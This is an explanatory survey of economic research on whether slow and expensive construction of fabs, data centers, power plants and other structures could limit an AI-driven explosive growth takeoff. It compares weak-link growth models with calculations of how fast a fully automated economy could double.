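# Can slow and costly construction hold back an AI-driven economic takeoff?

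## What a takeoff would have to build, and how construction could slow it

An AI-driven economic takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence makes the economy grow much faster than usual. No country has been through one. The idea is that AI systems, and later robots they control, will do most or all of the work people do now, so output could rise without more workers. That growth would still require new chip factories, data centers, power plants and transmission lines. Construction is among the industries that have improved least in rich countries over the past half century, so it could limit how fast the whole economy grows.

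### Growth rates and doubling times

*Explosive growth* means growth of world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the historical rate. The threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) refines this by requiring output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu, uses a slightly different threshold of ten times the average growth rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Income per person grew about 2% a year over the 20th century, so Clancy takes this to mean 20% a year, which would fit about ninety years of progress into ten.

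A *doubling time* is the time an economy or industry takes to double its output. At a steady growth rate g, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times the start |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Several East Asian economies have had double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries, but the world as a whole grows much more slowly. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Even in the IMF's optimistic scenario for AI, in which investment earns high returns, world output is only 0.6% above the baseline by 2029, according to the Chinese financial daily 中国证券报 (2026, *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期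 AI投资支撑经济韧性*).

Longer-run forecasts vary widely. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* polled economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Why AI growth needs physical capital

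In standard growth models, as Davidson explains, an economy combines capital, labor and technology to make output, then invests part of that output in more capital. On its own, this process slows down, because another machine adds little once workers are fully occupied with the machines they have. AI and robots could remove this limit by running the extra machines themselves. More capital would then produce more output, some of which would be invested in still more capital. The speed of this growth would depend on how quickly and cheaply the economy can add capital.

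AI models run on chips, which are made in fabs, some of the most complicated factories in existence. Data centers house and cool the chips, and power plants and grids supply the electricity. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs Alternatives, an investment manager, argues that power generation, grid equipment, cooling and related services earn about 10% of AI profits but make up "100% of the chokepoints". This is an investor's slogan rather than a measurement, but it places the scarcity in heavy equipment and building rather than in software.

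Later, the list grows to include nearly every kind of industrial building. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect machines to take over thinking before physical work, because a newly trained AI system can run in millions of copies at once, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions. They picture a whole set of factories reproducing itself, rather than single robots doing so, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

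*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this sort of physical expansion from growth in GDP, because major new products from AI could make GDP ambiguous, while tonnes of steel and square metres of floor would still be easy to count. An economy might in principle grow very fast by inventing better software and medicines while adding only modestly to its stock of buildings.

That stock has two main parts. *Structures* are buildings, power lines and other fixed works, while *equipment* means machines and computers. *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), the Bureau of Economic Analysis' guide to the US government's investment statistics, counts power plants, pipelines, railroad tracks and oil wells as structures, along with plumbing, heating, electrical systems and elevators that are an integral part of a building. Machinery, furniture and vehicles are equipment. In a data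 center, the servers are equipment, and the shell and built-in wiring are structures.

The distinction between equipment and structures matters because factories can make equipment and ship it to buyers, while crews mostly have to build structures on site. The two are still linked, because a building site can stand idle when a factory elsewhere has no spare capacity to make the equipment it needs. According to CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission construction, the availability of switchgear (the apparatus that switches and protects electrical circuits), generators and chillers now determines the pace of AI projects.

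### Price, delay and a limit on starts

Construction can hold growth back in three ways, and they respond differently to money.

The simplest way construction could slow a takeoff is by raising the price of each structure, so that a given budget buys fewer of them. At the end of 2024 the United States had 6.4 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction. Allianz's *Big beautiful data centers* valued it at about $74 billion, or $11.6 billion a gigawatt, excluding land, equipment and software. At twice the price, the same $74 billion would have bought 3.2 gigawatts. The effect of higher construction costs depends on their share of the total cost. For a new single-family house in the US, that share is around 60%, based on figures in Potter's 2025 essay for the Aspen Institute, so doubling construction costs would raise the price of the house by about 60% if nothing else changed.

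Delay means that each structure takes longer to build. A firm that orders a factory today and opens it in two years has its money tied up for those two years with nothing to sell. Davidson and Hadshar say a new factory usually takes one to two years, though very ambitious ones have taken less than one. Firms can pay to build faster, but the cost rises steeply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if the number of robots doubled every five months, new factories would have to go up in weeks, roughly fifty times faster than now, and they expect that attempting this would add very large costs.

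A limit on starts caps how many projects can go ahead at once, whatever anyone will pay. Suppose a region has enough electricians to wire ten data centers at a time, and each job takes two years. Five will open per year. CURT describes something close to this, with too few electricians to build AI campuses, hospitals, fabs and manufacturing plants, which all draw on the same workers. Permits can work the same way if an office approves a fixed number of projects a year. When electricians are scarce, developers bid against each other for the same crews and prices soon rise, but higher prices don't produce more buildings until somebody trains more electricians. The IMF says spending on chips, data centers, power and cooling has already raised demand for construction services, land, energy and skilled labor, 中国证券报 reported.

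Slow construction matters more if it permanently lowers the growth rate than if it only delays growth. An economy growing 30% a year multiplies its output about fourteenfold in ten years. If a transformer shortage stops growth for the first two years and then clears, output reaches that level after twelve years. If slow construction instead holds growth to 10% a year permanently, output takes more than 27 years to reach that level and keeps falling further behind what it would have been at 30% growth.

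A delay that recurs with every round of building has a lasting effect on growth. Suppose that each year, factories make all the parts for an equal number of new factories. If the new ones open at once, the stock doubles every year. If each takes a further year to assemble, growth settles at about 62% a year, and with three further years, at about 38%. The delay slows growth but never stops it. A limit on how much construction can start each year can slow growth more. If the number of building crews rises 3% a year and each crew builds no faster than before, the yearly volume of new structures can rise only 3% a year.

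Clancy and Besiroglu disagree over whether tasks that are hard for AI would block explosive growth or only delay it. Besiroglu argues that a delay is more likely. Once knowledge work was cheap, construction and some other sectors would become relatively expensive, investors would spend heavily on automating them, and growth would jump when they succeeded. Clancy answers that the same incentive has existed for a century, as wages and research budgets rose, yet growth stayed near 2%. A delay can also be so long that the difference wouldn't matter to anyone now alive. Markus' Academy, a webinar series at Princeton, summarizes one recent model as predicting that AI may bring explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay.

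### Productivity and substitution

Arguments about construction often use two measures of efficiency. *Labor productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains them with three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob has two workers and an excavator, and also digs a mile a day, so his labor productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so Bob and Alice use the same total inputs and have the same TFP. Carlos has the same crew and machine as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50% higher, perhaps because he schedules the work better.

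Growth in labor productivity is roughly the sum of TFP growth, growth in capital per hour worked (weighted by capital's share of costs), and a term for the skills of the workforce. An industry can therefore raise output per worker just by buying machines. For a takeoff in which robots work on building sites, TFP is the more informative measure, because free labor would not help much if each structure still required as much steel, machinery and time as before.

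Whether a backward construction industry drags down everything else depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose output Y depends on computing C and structures S, each with equal weight, and both start at 1:

Y = (½C^r + ½S^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

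Here σ is the elasticity. If computing becomes ten times more plentiful and structures don't change, then with σ = 0.5, r is −1 and output becomes 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8. With σ = 2, r is ½ and output becomes 4.3.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the computing | Output with 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

In the top row, a hundred times more computing adds almost nothing to output, and no amount of it could raise output above 2. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an equation of this family in their growth model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They use the term *weak links* for tasks that are essential to production but improve slowly, and so limit total output. Everyday experience offers some support for this. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic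 Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

The elasticity rises over time, however, as firms find ways to manage with fewer new structures. In the short run, data center equipment is useless without a building. Given a few years, firms can convert warehouses, run existing plants through the night, or move work to places with spare space.

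### Three views

Jones and Tonetti argue that weak links will keep growth modest for decades, because output will still depend on tasks that people perform and that improve slowly. Construction could be one of these weak links. Others expect machines to do construction just as they will do other work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure for the first doublings of a robot workforce, but grant that a single type of capital could hold back the rest if it were slow to get cheaper and had no substitute. A third group doubts that fast growth needs much new construction, because better software, new ideas and fuller use of existing factories and equipment could supply most of that growth.

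These positions differ on whether robots will do all the work on a building site or some tasks will still need people, how far other inputs can substitute for structures, and how much new building each extra unit of output requires. Laws and local politics are relevant to all of these positions, because construction by robots also requires permits.

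## The view that construction and other weak links will keep growth modest

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Dourado asked whether AI might transform daily life and still leave the economy much as it was. The internet and smartphones had already changed how nearly everyone works, yet US productivity, which grew quickly for about a decade after 1995, has grown slowly since. Dourado attributes the slow growth to bottlenecks in the biggest industries that better software does not remove.

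In housing, he blamed high prices in large cities mainly on land-use policy, which is a matter of local politics, and he doubted that machines such as Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas would change much on building sites. In energy, anyone who wants to build a wind farm, gas pipeline or transmission line can expect years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years, and the federal government opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person. In health care, a clinical trial that once cost $10,000 per patient now cost $500,000. Media was the only industry he was sure AI would disrupt, and it makes up perhaps 2% of world output.

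The figures since then fit Dourado's view but are a weak test of it. The IMF expects the world economy to grow slightly more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Choi and Lee, 2026) cites official US estimates that construction productivity fell by an average of 0.55% a year from 1987 to 2024, while productivity in private business as a whole rose 0.89% a year. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) supports his emphasis on land-use rules, finding that building firms are smaller and less productive in US cities with stricter rules. But people still did the building throughout this period, so the data can't show what would happen if robots took over. Dourado allowed that he could be wrong. As a teenager he watched a video of a surfer over a dial-up connection, at about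 one frame per second, and concluded that online video would never work. He adds that he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would contribute little to economic growth.

His essay lists obstacles without estimating how much they would slow growth. A slow industry that makes up 5% of the economy holds back the other 95% only if the rest can't easily manage without more of what that industry makes.

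### How a few slow tasks limit total output

Jones and Tonetti turn this condition into a model. They treat production as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. A farm has to till the soil and plant the seed, and doing twice as much of one is little use without the other. Total output Y combines the output Y_i of every task i:

Y = Z · (∫ α_i Y_i^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α_i is the importance of task i, Z is overall efficiency, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The earlier example with computing and structures used the same kind of equation with only two inputs. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the exponent on each task about −2.3. As machines increase the amount of a task that gets done, its term in the sum shrinks toward zero, and output depends increasingly on the tasks that are still scarce.

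Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing such a low elasticity. First, most studies find that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one. A survey of this research put the average at 0.3, and recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that substituting one task for another must be harder than substituting capital for labor. Second, if computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen as it became cheap and plentiful. In US private business, that share fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently.

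People or machines can do each task, and either can fully replace the other:

Y_i = ψ_k K_i + ψ_ℓ L_i

K_i and L_i are the capital and labor that firms assign to the task, and ψ_k and ψ_ℓ are the amounts that a unit of each can produce. Automation in this model is the switch from labor to capital, which firms make once ψ_k/r is at least ψ_ℓ/w, where r is the rental cost of capital and w is the wage. At the moment of the switch, capital and labor cost the same per unit of output, so the firm gains nothing immediately. It gains later because machines keep improving while workers' productivity hardly rises.

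To estimate how much this has mattered, Jones and Tonetti asked an AI tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when firms had automated them. It estimated that a third of tasks in US private business were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Together with official productivity data, these estimates imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later TFP growth.

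The answers from Deep Research, the AI tool, are the weakest part of the evidence. If the true pace of automation was half what it reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also lowered their estimate of machines' advantage across the industries they studied, from at least 5 points a year in their February 2026 draft to at least 3 in the March draft.

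The model implies surprisingly small gains from AI that can do only some kinds of work. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For software, about 2% of US output, the gain is under 1%. Jones and Tonetti also find that if AI did half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by just under a fifth. But this result is very sensitive to the elasticity. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at σ = 0.75 output more than triples.

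### Modest growth until 2075, or an explosion by 2060

Over time, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which makes machines much better and people slightly better. The improved machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

They simulate this process at two speeds. In one version, machines keep improving as fast as they have in US private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

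| | Private business speed | Computer industry speed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Income becomes infinite only in the equations and could not do so in a real economy, but the result does mean that growth in the faster simulation passes 30% a year at some point between 2040 and 2060. Even when machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, the weak links delay explosive growth by well over a decade.

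A single number, Φ, separates the two outcomes. It measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself, and growth explodes if it is above 1:

Φ ≈ (a + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here, a is the yearly improvement in people's productivity (0.5%), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output (3%). In private business, x is about 1.7%, so Φ is close to 1. In the computer industry, x is about 4% and Φ is about 2. A lower elasticity σ reduces Φ, which is how weak links slow the process.

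Growth in the slow simulation eventually rises far above 2.5%. The simulation's more exact value of Φ is 0.95, just below the threshold, and growth in its main version settles at 19% a year. Growth approaches this rate so slowly that almost none of the acceleration is visible by 2075. It stays low permanently only if people must always do some of the tasks. If 5% of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output by a factor of about 3.6. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. For the first 75 years of the slow simulation, nobody could tell which of these outcomes was coming.

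Jones makes a similar case without the equations in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026). He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, after 150 years of US growth near 2%. But the vast majority of weak links would have to be removed first. He notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. A summary of the essay on the economics blog Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), mentions limits closer to Dourado's. AI will not create more land or natural resources, and organizations and political systems may be slow to adapt.

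Some economists expect even less in the near term. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Acemoglu's (2025) estimate that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. The paper itself proposes a different weak link, the need for people to check AI's work. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that is human oversight would limit output. On a building site, robots could finish a structure quickly but then have to wait for a human inspector.

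### Applying the argument to buildings

The scarce input in Jones and Tonetti's model is human labor in general, and construction appears only as an example. They list rewiring a renovated building among the tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, along with running a kindergarten classroom and negotiating a delicate business deal.

The model also leaves out most of what makes construction slow. It has one kind of capital, and whatever firms invest becomes usable capital without delay:

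change in capital = investment − depreciation

Firms invest 20% of output each year, and 5% of existing capital wears out. Building a factory requires no permit or two-year wait, and there is no difference between the price of a building and the price of a computer.

For construction to hold back growth, structures must also be hard to replace with other inputs, and they must remain slow or expensive to build while machines improve elsewhere. Building could stay slow or expensive because some jobs on site still need people or, even with robot crews, because land, permits or specialized equipment are scarce.

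With these assumptions, slow construction would matter most in the simulation that ends in an explosion. Once machines can do every task, output depends only on the amount of capital and its productivity, so limits on building also limit growth. Slow construction would matter less in the slow simulation, because scarce human labor already keeps growth close to 2%.

### Cheaper machines in more expensive buildings

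Choi and Lee study structures as a separate input, so their work is the most direct evidence on how the high cost of construction affects growth. Between 1970 and 2020, US equipment prices fell 70% relative to the general price level, and computer prices fell more than 99%. The relative price of structures rose 81%, with increases for nearly every type of structure, including factories (74%), warehouses (87%) and electric power structures (72%). Choi and Lee attribute about half of the rise in construction's relative price since 1996 to falling productivity.

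Their growth model gives equipment (K_E) and structures (K_S) separate roles:

Y = A · K_E^0.147 · K_S^0.231 · L^0.622

L is labor and A is the stock of knowledge, which grows through research. Researchers also need equipment and structures, though they rely much more on equipment. Between 1970 and 2020, equipment became 2.9% cheaper and structures 1.0% more expensive each year, relative to other goods. In the model, cheaper equipment adds 1.32 percentage points a year to growth in output per person, and more expensive structures subtract 0.50. Population growth adds 0.64, mostly by supplying more researchers. The total is 1.46% a year, compared with actual growth of 1.69%.

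Most of the 0.50-point drag arises because expensive building leaves each worker with less factory space or power supply than they would otherwise have. This accounts for 0.38 points a year, which follows from the exponents in the equation: 0.231/0.622 × 1.01 = 0.38. More expensive laboratories and offices raise the cost of research directly, which takes off another 0.06 points. The last 0.06 points arise because lower output leaves less to spend on research of any kind, including equipment.

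Choi and Lee then test how far the result depends on their data and assumptions.

| Version of the calculation | Drag on growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.50 |
| Half of the price increase reflects better buildings | 0.25 |
| Firms can more easily replace structures with other inputs | about 0.4, falling below 0.35 |
| US structures prices rise as in the median high-income country | 0.21 |

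The second row deals with a long-standing problem in construction statistics. The price index may miss improvements in new houses, such as better insulation or finishes, and so count some of the increase in quality as an increase in price. Choi and Lee take their range for this error, roughly zero to 0.5 points a year, from earlier research by Garcia and Molloy. The upper end, which Choi and Lee consider a generous correction, would account for half of the rise in structures prices and so for half of the drag.

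For the third row, they drop the fixed exponents and use US data from 1963 to 2019 to estimate how easily firms substitute one input for another. The elasticity of substitution is 2.2 between structures and less-skilled labor, and 1.4 between that pair and the combination of equipment and skilled labor. As structures become more expensive, firms use fewer of them, so the drag shrinks over time. If this correction and the full quality correction both applied, the drag would be less than 0.2 points a year.

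Both elasticities are above one, which counts against treating structures as a weak link. Choi and Lee find a similar pattern across countries: where structures cost 1% more, equipment investment as a share of GDP is about 0.26% higher. But the US estimates come from a period when the price of structures rose slowly and firms had decades to adapt, while a company that needs somewhere to put its chips this year has far fewer options.

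The cross-country data give little direct evidence that costly construction holds back growth. Where equipment costs 10% more, income per person is about 2.8% lower. For structures the difference is about 0.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of 0.50 points therefore depends on the model and on price trends, and Choi and Lee do not show that countries with expensive buildings grow more slowly. The model also measures only the effect of price, leaving out construction time and any limit on how many projects can start at once.

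### Construction's share of the postwar slowdown

Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, find a larger role for construction. To explain why US trend growth fell by nearly 3 percentage points between 1950 and 2018, they divided the private economy into 16 industries and calculated how changes in each industry's productivity and workforce affected the others. Construction alone accounts for roughly 1 percentage point of the decline, which occurred between 1950 and 1980. D'Amico and colleagues interpret the results as a loss of 0.75 percentage points of annual growth, or more than a quarter of the slowdown.

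That is a lot for an industry that makes up about 5% of the private economy. Construction matters this much because other industries depend on it for their capital. Foerster and colleagues explained in a 2019 draft that construction and durable goods, which include machinery and computers, supply roughly 80% of the capital used in almost every industry. When construction becomes less efficient, every industry that needs buildings has less capital. A fall of one point in construction's productivity growth would therefore reduce GDP growth by about 0.15 points, almost three times the 0.05 points that its size alone would imply.

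The same multiplier would amplify an improvement, so if robots made construction much more productive, every industry that uses buildings would benefit. But Foerster and colleagues found that no industry had produced a steady, significant increase in trend growth in the past 70 years. Construction also can't explain the most recent part of the slowdown, because durable goods account for a decline of almost 2 points between 2000 and 2018.

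### Is the past a good guide to automation?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti object mainly to their use of past rates of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation, but points out that its main parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Recent progress in AI may have changed relationships that the model treats as fixed. Coey was responding to an earlier draft, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might come some time after 2100.

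One of his objections is especially relevant to construction. In the model, research improves productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in a real economy, companies would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever was holding them back. If buildings were the bottleneck, investors would fund construction robots and prefabricated parts. Besiroglu made much the same argument, and Clancy's reply that such incentives are nothing new applies here too.

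Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and allowing for AI that makes research itself more productive. Choi and Lee's results give some idea of what easier research would do. When they assume that past discoveries have no effect on how hard new ones are to find, instead of making them harder to find, growth rises from 1.46% to 6.37% a year. The drag from structures doubles to 1.04 points, but the boost from equipment triples to 4.05, so expensive buildings offset a smaller share of the gain.

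Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents an alternative model, in which machines learn to do tasks from data, and data from one task can help to automate another. If these links connect all the tasks, machines eventually take over all of them, however low the elasticity of substitution is. Growth can then explode within a finite time even when tasks are strong complements. But industries with weak links to the rest may take a long time to automate, and in the meantime a few industries can automate quickly while labor still dominates the wider economy. Construction could automate late if data from offices and factories proves of little use on building sites.

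A blogger writing as Bayesian Investor challenged this view more directly in July 2026. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest scenario he attributes to Jones reaches 13%. Nearly all of the difference comes from when they expect robots to arrive. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks they will be better than people at any task growth requires, including electrical work if needed. He bases this partly on the rapid increase in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that the trend will extend to physical work. Most of his argument depends on that assumption, because software tasks don't involve dexterity, durable hardware or the manufacture of millions of robots.

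Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. That is true only of labor. If robots can do all the work but the economy is short of power plants, the elasticity between electricity and everything else determines how much the shortage reduces output. He himself expects energy to be among the remaining limits after 2030, and expanding the energy supply involves a lot of construction.

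A drag of half a point, as in Choi and Lee's figures, would hardly matter to an economy growing 30% a year, but the drag would stay that small only if construction kept up with other industries. In their model, growth falls by about half a point for each point a year that the price of structures rises faster than other prices. The historical drag is small because that gap has been only about 1 point a year, and in a takeoff it could be much wider. If productivity rose 20% a year in the rest of the economy and not at all in construction, structures would become roughly 20% more expensive each year relative to other goods, and the drag would be about 10 points.

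This extrapolates the model far beyond the slow changes it describes and assumes an elasticity of one. With a lower elasticity, the loss would be greater and would grow over time. If robots raised productivity in construction as quickly as in other industries, the relative price of structures would stop rising, and this drag on growth would disappear.

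## The view that an automated economy could double every year or two

Robots that could do every job on a building site could also do every job in a factory, including making more robots. Growth would then no longer depend on the number of human workers. Binder considers this the decisive change, because until now nobody has been able to manufacture workers, however cheap machines became.

In Choi and Lee's equation for output, the exponents on equipment and structures add up to 0.378, so an economy that doubles both but keeps the same workforce produces only 30% more (2^0.378 ≈ 1.30). If the workforce doubles as well, output doubles. Human populations take decades to double, but a robot workforce could grow as fast as factories could build robots.

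Economists call the simplest version of this an AK model. Output is A × K, where K is all capital, including robots, and A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, then:

growth = s × A − d

If capital produces half its value in output each year (A = 0.5) and 5% of it wears out (d = 5%), an economy that reinvests all its output grows 45% a year, and one that reinvests a fifth grows 5%. Binder notes that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

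The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. He thinks the economy could double every month or so if there were substitutes for almost all factory workers. But a factory can make machines that quickly only because mines, power plants and roads already exist to supply it. Growth is much slower if those have to double too, and Binder's calculation includes them.

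### A worked example with two industries

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) defines this rate with a single growth factor, and the output of every good must be at least that factor times its input. This *maximum self-reproduction rate* is the fastest that an economy's capital can produce more of itself if all output goes back into production.

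Take an economy with only two industries, one making machines and one putting up buildings. Each needs some of both kinds of capital.

| Capital needed for $1 of yearly output | Machine-making | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Buildings | $0.70 | $0.20 |

Suppose the economy produces $3 million of machines and $2 million of buildings a year. This requires a stock of 0.75 × 3 + 0.75 × 2 = $3.75 million of machines and 0.70 × 3 + 0.20 × 2 = $2.5 million of buildings. New machines add 3/3.75, or 80%, to the stock of machines each year, and new buildings add 2/2.5, also 80%, to the stock of buildings. Because both stocks grow at the same rate, the economy can keep expanding in these proportions. If new capital starts producing immediately, output doubles in ln 2/0.8 years, or about ten months.

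No other mix can sustain faster growth. If the economy produced $2.5 million each of buildings and machines, the stock of buildings would grow 111% a year but the stock of machines only 67%, and empty buildings would pile up. In matrix terms, the 3-to-2 mix is an eigenvector of the table, because multiplying the table by it gives the same mix scaled up by 1.25. That factor is the eigenvalue, and the maximum growth rate is its reciprocal, 1/1.25 = 0.8, or 80% a year.

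In this example, inefficient construction also slows the growth of the whole economy. If the construction industry needed twice as much of both kinds of capital for the same output, the maximum rate would fall from 80% to 62%. If 10% of all capital also wore out each year, it would fall to 52%.

### Binder's calculation for 398 industries

Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to the US economy. The main data source is the official input-output table for 2017, which records what each industry buys from every other industry. The equation is:

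x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of the yearly outputs of 398 industries, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services used up, B gives the stock of equipment and structures needed, and D gives the replacements for capital that wears out. Households get nothing, so whatever remains after Ax and Dx goes into new capital. The calculation also counts public roads, water systems and power utilities, which raise the total capital stock from $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

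In the model, industries buy labor in the form of robots and computing. Physical work requires robot bodies at $30,000 each, and a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. Binder estimates that humanoid robots currently cost a few hundred thousand dollars because companies make so few of them, but they use much the same parts as cars. All work, physical or mental, also requires computing. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of a data center, and replaces about 130 workers.

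The table shows the maximum growth rate per year, with the doubling time in years in parentheses.

| How plants run | Free labor | With robots and computing | Robots and computing ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.9) | 0.72 (1.0) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 (0.8) | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.46 (1.5) |
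| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (0.5) | 1.26 (0.6) | 0.69 (1.0) |

These rates compound continuously, so 0.79 means output grows about 120% over a year. The threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, is 0.26 on this scale, and every figure in the table is above it. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the bottom two rows, because robots can work at night but machines still need cooling and repair.

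In August 2026, Binder wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his own figures show growth falling by about 40%. The computing estimate could also be off by more than a factor of ten. It assumes that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion calculations per second, and plausible estimates of that number span a factor of 10,000.

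In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output to nearly 20% and become the largest industry. Machinery would rise from 1.1% to 17% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, while robot manufacturing would account for just 1.4%. Structures also make up about half the value of the capital that industries need. An automated economy would therefore rely on construction far more than today's does, even with no human workers.

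Other rich countries give similar results. Assuming free labor and plants running as they do now, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54 across 16 countries. He leaves out Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look wrong.

### Mining, energy and consumption

Rapid growth would push mining companies toward poorer ores and deeper wells, which take more capital per ton. Over the first several doublings of the economy, Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital for the same output, and iron mines about 1.5 times. This lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

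Oil and gas matter much more. If all mining and drilling needed ten times as much capital, the maximum growth rate with plants running around the clock would fall from 0.79 to 0.32, mostly because of oil and gas. The world has already extracted roughly half of its recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. So Binder also calculates growth rates for an economy that runs on electricity from other sources.

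| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at costs projected for 2030 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

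Even these figures are probably too high for solar, because four hours of storage won't last through a winter night, and the calculation omits the extra transmission lines and backup plants that a grid needs. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a more basic limit, which is the energy needed to make the panels. If a panel takes a year to generate that much energy, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than a rate of 1.0 per year, however cheap everything else becomes.

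Binder's summary of his results uses a milder assumption. It doubles the capital that mining needs to account for both poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels, which leaves the maximum rate at 0.70. The direct estimates for electric grids in his detailed model are lower, at 0.45 and 0.50, so the summary makes the switch look easier. The August article is closer to the detailed results, with doubling times for an electrified economy nearer two years than one.

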